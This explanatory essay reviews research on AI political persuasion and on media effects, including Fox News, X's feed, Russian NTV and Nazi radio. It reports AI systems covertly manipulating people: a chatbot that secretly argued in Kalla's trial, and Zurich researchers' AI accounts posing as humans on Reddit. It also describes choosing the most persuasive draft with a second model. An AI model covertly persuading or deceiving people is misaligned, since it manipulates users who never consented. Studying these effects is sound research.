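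In the version of the study later published in *Nature*, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many human forecasts, which is harder to match than one person's guess because averaging cancels some of the individual errors. But the model predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary. If it always doubled the effects, a campaign could halve the model's predictions. Combining the model's forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

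A correlation of 0.85 across many different experiments doesn't mean that the model could choose well between similar advertisements. Some of the experiments had much larger effects than others, and a forecaster can get a high correlation by telling the large from the small. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and the forecaster's errors have one of six. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, the correlation is:

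10 ÷ √(10² + 6²) ≈ 0.86

If the same forecaster then ranks advertisements whose true effects have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the correlation falls to:

1.5 ÷ √(1.5² + 6²) ≈ 0.24

The real drop might be smaller, because a forecaster may make the same mistake about all the advertisements for one candidate, which doesn't affect how they rank against each other. But the *Nature* version also found lower correlations in 15 "megastudies", each of which compared many ways of changing the same opinion or behaviour, though these correlations were still about as good as those of pooled expert forecasts.

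GPT-4's forecasts were also weaker outside surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that they correlated weakly with the results of field experiments and with differences in effect between demographic groups. Both matter to persuaders because field results are closer to what happens in a campaign and targeting relies on group differences.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reported more encouraging results. Their models predicted the outcomes of field experiments with up to 78 percent accuracy. The 276 experiments were in economics, according to *The AI interviewer*, and the method seems to struggle with some subjects, including complex social issues. The two findings may also be compatible, since a model could often be right about whether something will work and still be poor at predicting how well.

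*The AI interviewer* also describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of human participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which an effect depends on another condition or on who the participants are. A prediction that a message works on average is therefore more reliable than a prediction that it works on young women but not on old men.

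Surveys of simulated voters may make targeting look more useful than it is. The Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated voters tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. A campaign that trusted such a survey might write separate messages for groups that would have responded similarly to a single message.

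Better training can make the simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. In studies the best model had never seen, this training brought the distribution of its answers 36 percent closer to that of real participants.

However, a model that gives realistic answers may not forecast persuasion accurately. It could correctly predict that 60 percent of people support a tax and still be wrong about whether an argument would raise that to 61 or 70 percent. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examined this problem using experiments in many countries, and found that the size of models' errors in estimating effects varied substantially with the type of message, the outcome and the wording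 of the researchers' instructions to the model. Errors that vary between messages are more harmful than an error that doubles every effect, because they can lead to ranking the messages in the wrong order.

The most direct evidence that AI forecasts can help a persuader comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who made one model more persuasive by having a second model choose between its draft replies. The second model had been trained on tens of thousands of real persuasive conversations, which most campaigns don't have. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could collect far more, if it could measure whether they changed their minds.

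An AI that refuses to write harmful messages might still help someone spread them by predicting which existing ones would do the most harm. Bickley notes that the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

### The same instruction on different models

Researchers have also struggled to predict how to make an AI more persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, an AI was most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence, which looked like a useful general rule.

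Chen, Kalla and Le then gave exactly the same instruction to four newer models. The table shows the change in the share of people supporting the model's side, averaged over immigration and the minimum wage:

| Model | Told only to persuade (percentage points) | Told to use information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
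| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |

The three gains are small enough to be due to chance. The loss for GPT-4.1 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is a much less likely explanation. Someone who had read the earlier study and used its best instruction with GPT-4.1 would have lost about a quarter of the model's persuasive effect.

The two experiments also differed in country, issues and how they measured opinion, so the model may not be the only reason their results conflict. But within the second experiment, all four models had the same issues and participants, and only GPT-4.1 became clearly less persuasive. An instruction that makes models more persuasive on average can therefore make a particular model less so. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a persuader would have to keep repeating the tests.

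### When people influence one another

Message tests measure how people respond on their own. In ordinary life, people also notice what others like and share, which can make a message's success much harder to predict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed this with music in an experiment often called Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

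Researchers invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could observe eight times how the same songs fared.

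When people could see what others had chosen, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose on their own came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. In a second version of the experiment, the website listed songs in order of popularity, which made success more unequal and less predictable.

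A few early downloads, partly due to chance, encouraged more people to try a song, which brought it still more downloads. Even if the researchers had known everyone's taste perfectly, they could not have predicted which songs those first few people would happen to choose.

The success of political messages that spread by sharing is also hard to predict. Suppose a campaign shows a video to 1,000 people, and each viewer passes it on to an average of 0.8 new viewers. The first 1,000 viewers bring in 800, who bring in 640, and so on, for a total of 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5,000. If each viewer passes it on to an average of 0.9 new viewers instead, the total doubles to 10,000. By comparison, even a very good advertisement is rarely twice as persuasive as the average one. A survey test can estimate how persuasive the video is, but it reveals little about how many people will share it, because each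 participant watches alone.

The comparison with music has limits. Downloading a song by an unknown band costs nothing, and few people have loyalties that would stop them. Voters who already support a party may care less about what is popular among strangers. A campaign can also avoid much of the uncertainty by paying for every showing of a message instead of relying on people to share it. If it can't afford that, it could release many videos and spend its money on the ones that start to spread.

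## Whether AI persuasion works outside paid studies

AI has so far persuaded people much less in ordinary use than in experiments where they agree to a persuasive conversation. In the most direct comparison, a chatbot that included arguments about a policy in everyday conversations over eight weeks shifted support for it by one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

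### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla released this experiment in November 2026, having registered its plan in advance. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but people in one of them each had one conversation afterwards in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

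The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about nine points out of 100 if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. That is close to the usual result in survey experiments, so the participants were not unusually stubborn and the policy was not unusually hard to argue about. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is less than one point on the same scale.

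An effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow the interval. The covert chatbot almost certainly had a smaller effect than the open conversation, and it may have had anywhere from no effect to a third of the open conversation's.

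### Why the covert chatbot did so little

Secrecy is probably not the reason. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on persuasive chatbots, using 60 British policy positions on which earlier AI conversations had been especially effective. A simple label made little difference, but a card stating that the chatbot was meant to persuade and showing its exact instructions made it less persuasive. If people resist more when they know a chatbot's purpose, hiding that purpose should make it more persuasive.

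More likely, the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. If only a tenth of its users raised the policy, but each moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. But the average would be the same if every user had raised the policy and the chatbot's remarks had been only a tenth as persuasive.

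If the effect was small because the subject rarely came up, an AI company could increase it several times over by raising the subject more often, for example through suggested questions or a daily news summary. If the subject came up often and the arguments still did little, raising it more often would probably add little.

The open conversation also had the advantage of coming after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The effect of an argument from the first week might have mostly faded by the end of the trial. Politeness may also explain part of the gap, since only people who had the open conversation could guess which answer the researchers wanted.

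Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reasonable for a chatbot that waits for one economic policy to come up, but people may ask more often about vaccines, crime or a candidate they have just seen on the news. A more capable model might also find more natural openings to persuade, and people may trust an assistant they have relied on for years more than one they used for eight weeks.

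Someone seeking power would also have little reason to limit their persuasion to one policy. A chatbot could favour the same party whenever it discussed taxes, immigration, schools or policing, so its users would encounter its arguments far more often. Nobody has tested whether many small nudges would together change how people vote.

### Reach and persuasiveness

The number of people a message persuades is the number it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each of them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An invented example shows what follows:

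| Message | People reached | Effect (percentage points) | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average message, typical reach | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Excellent message, typical reach | 10,000 | 3 | 300 |
| Average message, high reach | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Because the two quantities multiply, their logarithms add, which makes it possible to say how much each contributes. Suppose that a message one standard deviation above average in reach gets ten times the audience, that one a standard deviation above average in persuasiveness has 1.5 times the effect, and that the two are unrelated. The logarithms of 10 and 1.5 are 1 and 0.18, so reach accounts for this share of the variation in (the logarithm of) total impact:

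1² ÷ (1² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

In other words, almost all of the difference between messages that matter and messages that don't would come from how many people saw them.

Reach is still hard to obtain, because it costs money and, when it relies on people sharing a message, depends heavily on luck. A large audience may also consist mainly of people who already agree. A campaign that has already bought a fixed number of showings can improve its results only by making a better advertisement.

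The argument does change what the stealth trial implies for a company with a very popular chatbot. If such a company had 100 million adult users and moved one in a hundred of them, it would gain a million supporters. A campaign using open conversations with a 21-point effect would need about 4.8 million conversations to gain as many. If people accepted as rarely as they did when Chen and colleagues offered them a dollar on Facebook and Instagram, the campaign would have to show its advertisement to about 540 million people, more than the population of the United States. A weak method with a huge audience could therefore win more supporters than a strong one that few people agree to, provided that the weak method's true effect isn't zero.

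### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms tried to solve the problem of reach by having AI text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns gave language models approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The models could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", used the technology while running for the House as a Democrat in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia.

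Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, writes that in one campaign only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 targeted voters, that would be 170 replies and 17 to 34 exchanges of at least an hour.

For unsolicited messages, these figures are not bad. The reply rate is about twice the rate at which people took up the offer of a dollar on Facebook and Instagram, and an hour is much longer than the nine minutes of a typical experimental conversation. But people may spend most of the hour between their first and last texts doing something else, and a reply may be a request to stop. The voters who stay longest may also already support the candidate, so a campaign could have many long exchanges and win over almost nobody.

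The psychologist David Rand, who has helped run several of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, says it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot in the first place (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). He still expects chatbots to become more important in campaigns.

Unwanted messages may also reduce goodwill toward a candidate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research makes people see the message and never asks whether they find such outreach acceptable. Their experiment in the United States and Britain studied those judgments, and they describe one penalty for trying to persuade and another for using AI. Experiments that measure only changes in opinion among paid participants will miss any loss of goodwill among people who delete the text in annoyance.

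A chatbot can be useful to a campaign even if it persuades nobody. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that the bots gather information about what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. Some people in the texting business expect the bots to transform campaigning, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

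Before Wisconsin's 2026 supreme court election, the group Defend Our Courts and the texting company Convos used a "virtual assistant" chatbot to write to voters they had identified as undecided and offer to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, Wisconsin Public Radio reported, but the result alone can't show whether the chatbot helped. Kalla and Broockman would expect persuasion to work best in this kind of contest, where the ballot has no party labels.

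### What an election result can and can't show

The same difficulty affects the evidence Tadepalli considers most compelling. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent. He argues that if those ads had changed minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

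However, polls already include the effects of most advertising. If an advertisement wins a voter over in September, she will tell a pollster so in October, and the poll will predict her vote correctly. Persuasion can make the result differ from the final polls only if it happens after them.

Many other things can make it differ too. Roughly:

polling miss = errors in the polls + other late changes + late effect of AI messages

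Tadepalli knows only the total polling error. Pollsters might have reached too few Democrats, which alone would have led them to underestimate the party by 4.5 points. If AI advertisements had then gained Republicans half a point in the final days, the polls would still have missed by four points.

The polling miss can rule out very large effects. If factors other than AI typically make polls wrong by about three points in either direction, then Democrats beating their polls by four points is compatible with late AI messages having any effect from costing Republicans about ten points to gaining them about two. A late gain of five points would be hard to reconcile with the result. This is some evidence that AI can't yet swing whole electorates. But the result doesn't rule out a gain of two points, and ordinary campaign advertising rarely gains close to that much.

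The polling miss would support the opposite conclusion just as well. Parsi is a Democrat, and Defend Our Courts has backed judges aligned with the Democrats, so someone who believed in AI canvassing could say that Democrats beat their polls because of their chatbots.

Spending on AI-generated advertisements is also a poor measure of how much AI persuasion took place. Using AI to make a 30-second video may save a campaign money on actors and editing, but the video doesn't answer questions or respond to objections, which is how language models outperformed human debaters. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective. They may be right, but political professionals have been barely better than chance at judging which messages work.

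### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments have tried to use AI persuasion covertly, and the known attempts have had little success. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In its first report, according to Tadepalli, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

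These failures fit the argument about exposure. ChatGPT could write as many posts as the operators wanted but couldn't get them followers. A low score on the scale therefore shows that few people saw the posts, and is weak evidence of how those people responded.

The report is also more than two years old, and AI has become much more persuasive since then. It covers only operations that OpenAI discovered among its own users, so it would miss an agency that runs a freely available model on its own computers. Careful operations are also less likely to be caught than clumsy ones. An operation that reached millions of people would probably attract attention eventually, so the lack of any well-known success is some evidence that none has succeeded at that scale. It is much weaker evidence about operations aimed at a few thousand people.

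Tadepalli gives a more recent example from the United States, where the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that an unknown account repeating a slogan has ever changed anyone's mind. He is probably right, but nobody measured whether these accounts did.

### The Reddit experiment

AI was far more successful when University of Zurich researchers used it on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users, where people who post an opinion award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes it. The researchers summarised their results in *Can AI Change Your View?*:

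| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with guesses about the author's personal traits | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI trained on earlier successful comments | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and the system typically waited about 15 minutes before posting so that the account would look human. For the personalised replies, another model inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Personalisation made almost no difference to how persuasive the replies were, just as personal information had added little in survey experiments. Training a model to imitate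 successful comments seems to have made its replies less persuasive.

The table compares AI replies with typical human ones, but it doesn't show how many more people changed their minds because of the AI. Measuring that would require posts without an AI reply, and the researchers assigned every post to one of the three AI versions. If a post gets ten human replies, each with an independent 3 percent chance of earning a delta, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent. Some of the people who gave the AI a delta would therefore probably have given one to a human without the AI reply.

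The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, more than half of the total, which left 478. Even if the AI had earned no deltas on the excluded posts, its average success rate would be about 7 percent, still more than twice the human rate. But a delta is easy to give, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a month later.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The university's ethics committee had approved the project, and the researchers planned to tell the community afterward. When they did, in 2025, the moderators and many users objected strongly to the deception, and the researchers decided not to publish the full study. So other researchers can't examine the results in detail, and few are likely to repeat an experiment that caused so much anger.

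The results don't contradict Kalla's, because the Reddit users had asked for counterarguments. They were more like participants in an openly persuasive conversation than people who mentioned a policy while using a chatbot for something else.

### When people ask the questions

People who ask a chatbot political questions also give it their attention without being paid. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argues that if AI becomes the main way people search, shop and get political information, even a small effect per conversation would give the AI's owner enormous power, because it would reach so many people so often. It also warns that people have often overestimated the influence of new media.

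Kalla's trial is the closest test of this idea, since its chatbot argued only when the subject came up. But an average across all users can hide a large effect on a few. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates the night before an election has chosen the subject, will probably read the whole answer and can act on it within hours. Most persuasion weakens over time, but this effect would have little time to fade before she votes. The chatbot could also influence her by including some facts and omitting others, without making an open argument that she might resist.

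Campaigns would struggle to use this opportunity because voters put such questions to assistants that somebody else controls. Convos tries to create a similar habit by letting voters who receive a text write back to the same number at any time. Its co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that the company is "just as much a tool for the voter". But a voter who wants a neutral answer has little reason to ask a candidate's chatbot. The company that runs a popular general assistant has a much better opportunity, as would anyone who secretly gained control of the assistant.

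### Ineffective, badly tried or hidden

The lack of visible AI persuasion could mean that it doesn't work in ordinary life, that nobody has done it well yet, or that it works but nobody can detect it. Only Kalla's trial is good evidence that it doesn't work, because it randomly assigned people to the covert chatbot and measured the effect on their opinions. The figures from the midterms and OpenAI's report mostly show that few people paid attention, so we can't tell from them whether people would have been persuaded if they had.

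Campaigns also seem not to have used AI very well. Convos, for example, builds its chatbots entirely from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. Short texts drawn from a campaign website lack the length and factual detail that seem to explain why AI was more persuasive than people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Campaigns may have good reasons for restricting their chatbots, since a bot that invents a position for its candidate could cause a scandal, but the restrictions make the midterms a poor test of what AI could do with fewer of them.

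People may also fail to notice persuasion, or misjudge whether it influenced them. During the experiment, none of the Reddit users raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. Tang and Shin (2026) warn in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its answers* that the same could happen with advertising. Many of their participants said the AI had influenced their decisions, but people are not very good at judging what has influenced them.

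A campaign may be unable to measure a real effect of its messages, even if it knows exactly which ones it sent. Suppose 1.7 percent of voters reply to a chatbot's text, 15 percent of those have a long conversation, and one in ten of these switches to the campaign's side. The campaign would gain about 2.6 supporters for every 10,000 voters it texted, or 0.026 percentage points. It would need about 60 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect by comparing voters who got the text with voters who didn't, which is too large a comparison for any campaign to run.

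A better design would borrow the placebo conversations from Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments. The chatbot could send everyone the same first text, then randomly give those who replied either a persuasive conversation or one about something else. Under the same assumptions, the difference between the two groups would be 1.5 percentage points, and about 17,400 people in each group would be enough to detect it. That would take about two million texts, and more if not everyone answered the survey afterwards. A national party could run this experiment, but a House candidate could not, because a congressional district doesn't have that many voters.

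## What sustained or one-sided media exposure does

The best evidence against minimal effects comes from media that people followed for months or years. Fox News, an independent television channel in Russia and Nazi-controlled radio all changed how people voted, with effects ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to almost nine points. These outlets already had a regular audience, which most campaigns and their chatbots lack.

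### Learning from accidents

Researchers cannot randomly assign large populations to watch a television channel for years, so most of this evidence comes from natural experiments, such as the uneven arrival of Fox News on cable. Radio provides others because signals weaken with distance and behind hills, so two similar villages may differ only in whether people there can pick up the news. A television channel's number also affects how much people watch it, because viewers often start from the popular low-numbered channels and stop at something nearby.

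Access to a channel is never quite random. Broadcasters build transmitters near cities, and cable companies add channels where they expect customers, so places with better access might have voted differently anyway. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, then check whether voting trends already differed before the channel arrived. Comparing places also misses any influence that reaches all of them, such as when other broadcasters pick up the channel's stories.

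### Fox News comes to town

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. By November 2000, it was on cable in about 20 percent of the 9,256 towns studied by DellaVigna and Kaplan, who compared how far each town's presidential vote had moved since 1996.

DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points when they compared similar towns in the same district or county and gave more weight to towns with more voters. Without these adjustments, Fox appears to have hurt the Republicans, whose share rose by 5.9 points in towns with the channel and 7.1 in towns without it. But the two groups of towns were not alike, because Fox had mostly gone to larger towns with bigger cable systems.

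The result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments, which change its sign, and an earlier draft of the study found no effect. That draft gave villages as much weight as cities and included towns with unreliable data. The most reassuring check uses towns that added Fox between 2000 and 2003. If such towns had been turning Republican for other reasons, the shift should have begun before the channel arrived, but the estimated shift between 1996 and 2000 was −0.01 points (standard error 0.12).

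*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found another fault in the data. Nearly 40 percent of the places counted as having no Fox on cable in 2000 did have it. More accurate records reduced the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

An effect of that size can still decide a very close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated from their original estimates that Fox shifted about 10,800 votes in Florida, roughly 20 times the 537-vote margin that won George W. Bush the state and the presidency.

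Fox also seems to have changed more than opinions of individual candidates. It raised the Republican vote for the Senate by about 0.7 points, though it hardly mentioned most of those races. The effect was not detectably larger in New York, where Fox covered Hillary Clinton's campaign heavily.

The effect did not fade either. Towns that had Fox by 2000 moved another 0.2 points towards the Republicans by 2004, too little to distinguish from zero. This is little evidence of whether the effect would last after exposure stopped, because people in those towns could keep watching.

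### The channel's number

By 2002, almost every cable subscriber could get Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared places where Fox had different channel numbers. New channels often took the next free number, which depended on when the local cable company finished its negotiations and upgraded its equipment. In 2008, the Republican candidate, John McCain, did 0.27 points better for every ten positions earlier Fox appeared in the channel lineup, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news*.

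Cable companies do not appear to have given Fox better channel numbers where people already liked it. Fox's cable channel number did not predict how places had voted in 1996, before Fox had much of an audience, or how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched Fox. Satellite subscribers had the same channel list nationwide, so only their tastes could have made them watch more in some areas than in others.

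Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a typical difference in channel number made people watch Fox for 2.5 more minutes a week, and that this raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the viewers it affected. They then built a model in which people prefer channels that share their views, and their views move towards the channels they watch. It gives these estimates of how much lower the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been without Fox on cable:

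| Election | Loss without Fox (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 |
| 2004 | 3.59 |
| 2008 | 6.34 |

The effect grew because more people watched Fox and its coverage became more conservative. Bush won about 51 percent of the two-party vote in 2004, so the model implies that he would have lost the popular vote without Fox. By comparison, Sides and colleagues estimated that even an extreme swing in television advertising moves a presidential vote by half a percentage point.

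The later estimates are much less certain than the first. The data show the effect of watching a few minutes more or less, and the model extrapolates from this to a country with no Fox. People whose viewing depends on a channel's number are probably casual viewers, who may be easier to influence than loyal ones. Without Fox, someone might also have started another conservative channel. For MSNBC, which became more liberal during these years, the estimated effect of extra viewing was zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

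### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla ran a randomized experiment to test how partisan television affects its regular viewers. In September 2020, they recruited 763 Fox viewers, who typically watched the channel for about 14 hours a week (Fortune, 2022). They offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week, and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen (Columbia Journalism Review). About 92 percent of the participants were Republicans.

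After a month, the people paid to watch CNN knew more about subjects that Fox had played down. They had also become more critical of Donald Trump and other Republican politicians, including over the coronavirus, though they had not turned into typical CNN viewers. So even committed partisans changed some of their opinions during a presidential campaign, when one more advertisement or doorstep visit has almost no effect.

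Broockman and Kalla's explanation is what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that help its side and leaves out those that don't. Such filtering bypasses much of the vigilance Mercier describes, because viewers can't weigh a story they haven't heard.

When the payments stopped, most participants returned to their old viewing habits, and the changes largely faded. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media have power partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives". A rival who wanted to undo Fox's influence would therefore need to keep Fox viewers watching something else, and few of them would do so without being paid.

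The quizzes probably made participants pay closer attention than ordinary viewers do. The researchers also never told them to stop watching Fox, and Truth or Fiction notes that some may have recorded it to watch later, which would make the measured effect too small. Because CNN also chooses its stories, the experiment shows the effect of replacing one selection of news with another rather than the effect of removing bias.

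### X's feed algorithm

Social media platforms can change what people see by changing their feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users of X to use either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed adds posts from other accounts and changes the order.

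Three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. Because the researchers assigned feeds at random, they could measure what happened when people switched the algorithm on and when they switched it off. The table gives the effects in percentage points:

| Outcome | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
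| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index of all the political questions, switching it on made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, or about three points on a 100-point scale if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. That is about a quarter of the immediate effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI. Switching the algorithm on did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

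Gauthier and colleagues think the effect of switching on the algorithmic feed is hard to reverse because it changed whom people followed. Users new to the feed began following conservative activists it had shown them. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it. The Fox viewers' month with CNN made no similar change to what they would see afterward, so they went back to their old channel when the payments ended.

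This could also explain why researchers found no political effect when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 election, because those users had already spent years with the algorithm. In an experiment reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, substantially reducing how much people saw from sources that shared their politics also didn't make them less polarized.

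Another possible explanation for the difference is that the quarter of X users who had chosen the chronological feed are unusually easy to influence in ways that the researchers could not measure. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged.

The experiment is evidence about a tilted feed rather than a one-sided one. Conservative posts made up 17 percent of the algorithmic feed and 15 percent of the chronological one, while about a third of both feeds was liberal. The feeds differed more in their sources, with the algorithmic feed showing 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists. A small tilt over seven weeks apparently changed some opinions, but nobody measured whether it changed votes.

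### When the state controls the airwaves

In Russia in 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares how places with and without access to NTV voted in that year's parliamentary election. It estimates that NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

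These effects are far larger than Fox's in 2000, perhaps because NTV gave people information that no other national channel would. But the government's party was only a few months old, so few voters can have felt much loyalty to it. An independent channel might achieve less where people have voted for the same party all their lives.

Political news on German radio leaned against the Nazis between 1930 and early 1933, and the party did worse where people could hear it. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same network served the Nazis, and he held an election on 5 March. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, an early version of a study by Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, reports that one month of Nazi control was enough to undo all of radio's earlier effect.

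The Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents during that month. Comparing places with good and bad radio reception helps separate the effect of propaganda from the effect of violence, because people faced the violence whether or not they could hear the radio. The comparison can't fully separate the two, since the broadcasts might also have frightened people into voting for the Nazis.

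Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that, after the Nazi regime had silenced its rivals, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

Hitler's speeches before he took power seem to have mattered much less. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared changes in the Nazi vote in places Hitler did and did not visit, across five national elections between 1927 and 1933. They found the speeches had a negligible effect. According to a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, economic and political conditions mattered more.

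The one exception was the 1932 presidential run-off, which followed an "extraordinarily short, intense, and one-sided campaign", according to the study quoted in The Forward's *How Much Did Hitler’s Speeches Really Help The Nazis?* This fits the idea that persuasion works better without an opponent, but it is a single election, and Hitler lost it by 16 points.

The study may understate the speeches' effect. Newspapers and word of mouth carried them to places Hitler never visited, so the comparison measures only the added effect of a visit. It also assumes, as IFLScience points out, that visits during earlier campaigns had no lasting influence. Still, if hearing Hitler in person had won over many people, the Nazi vote should have risen more where he spoke.

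### What a campaign lacks

A campaign lasts for weeks or months, faces an opponent who replies, and has to pay to reach audiences through other people's channels. The owner of a popular channel can reach its audience every day and decides what they hear about. Researchers have only partly worked out which of these advantages matters most.

The effect of duration is the hardest to isolate. Fox's estimated effect grew between 2000 and 2008, but so did its audience and its slant. Experiments on repeated messages have so far found little sign that effects build up. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports that slanted YouTube recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage changed opinions little. That could be because influence takes time, or because such recommendations never have much effect.

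The evidence that rival channels matter is better. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that every ten additional cable channels in a town reduced Fox's effect by 0.13 to 0.19 points. People with more choice may have heard more balanced news or just watched less Fox. Martin and Yurukoglu's model also implies that cable news would have much more influence over elections if one owner controlled several channels.

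A persuader does not need a monopoly, however. Every town in DellaVigna and Kaplan's study had CNN, and Fox only needed viewers who preferred not to watch CNN. A channel that people enjoy can create its own one-sided exposure even when many alternatives are available. This is less useful for winning over opponents, who are the most likely to watch something else.

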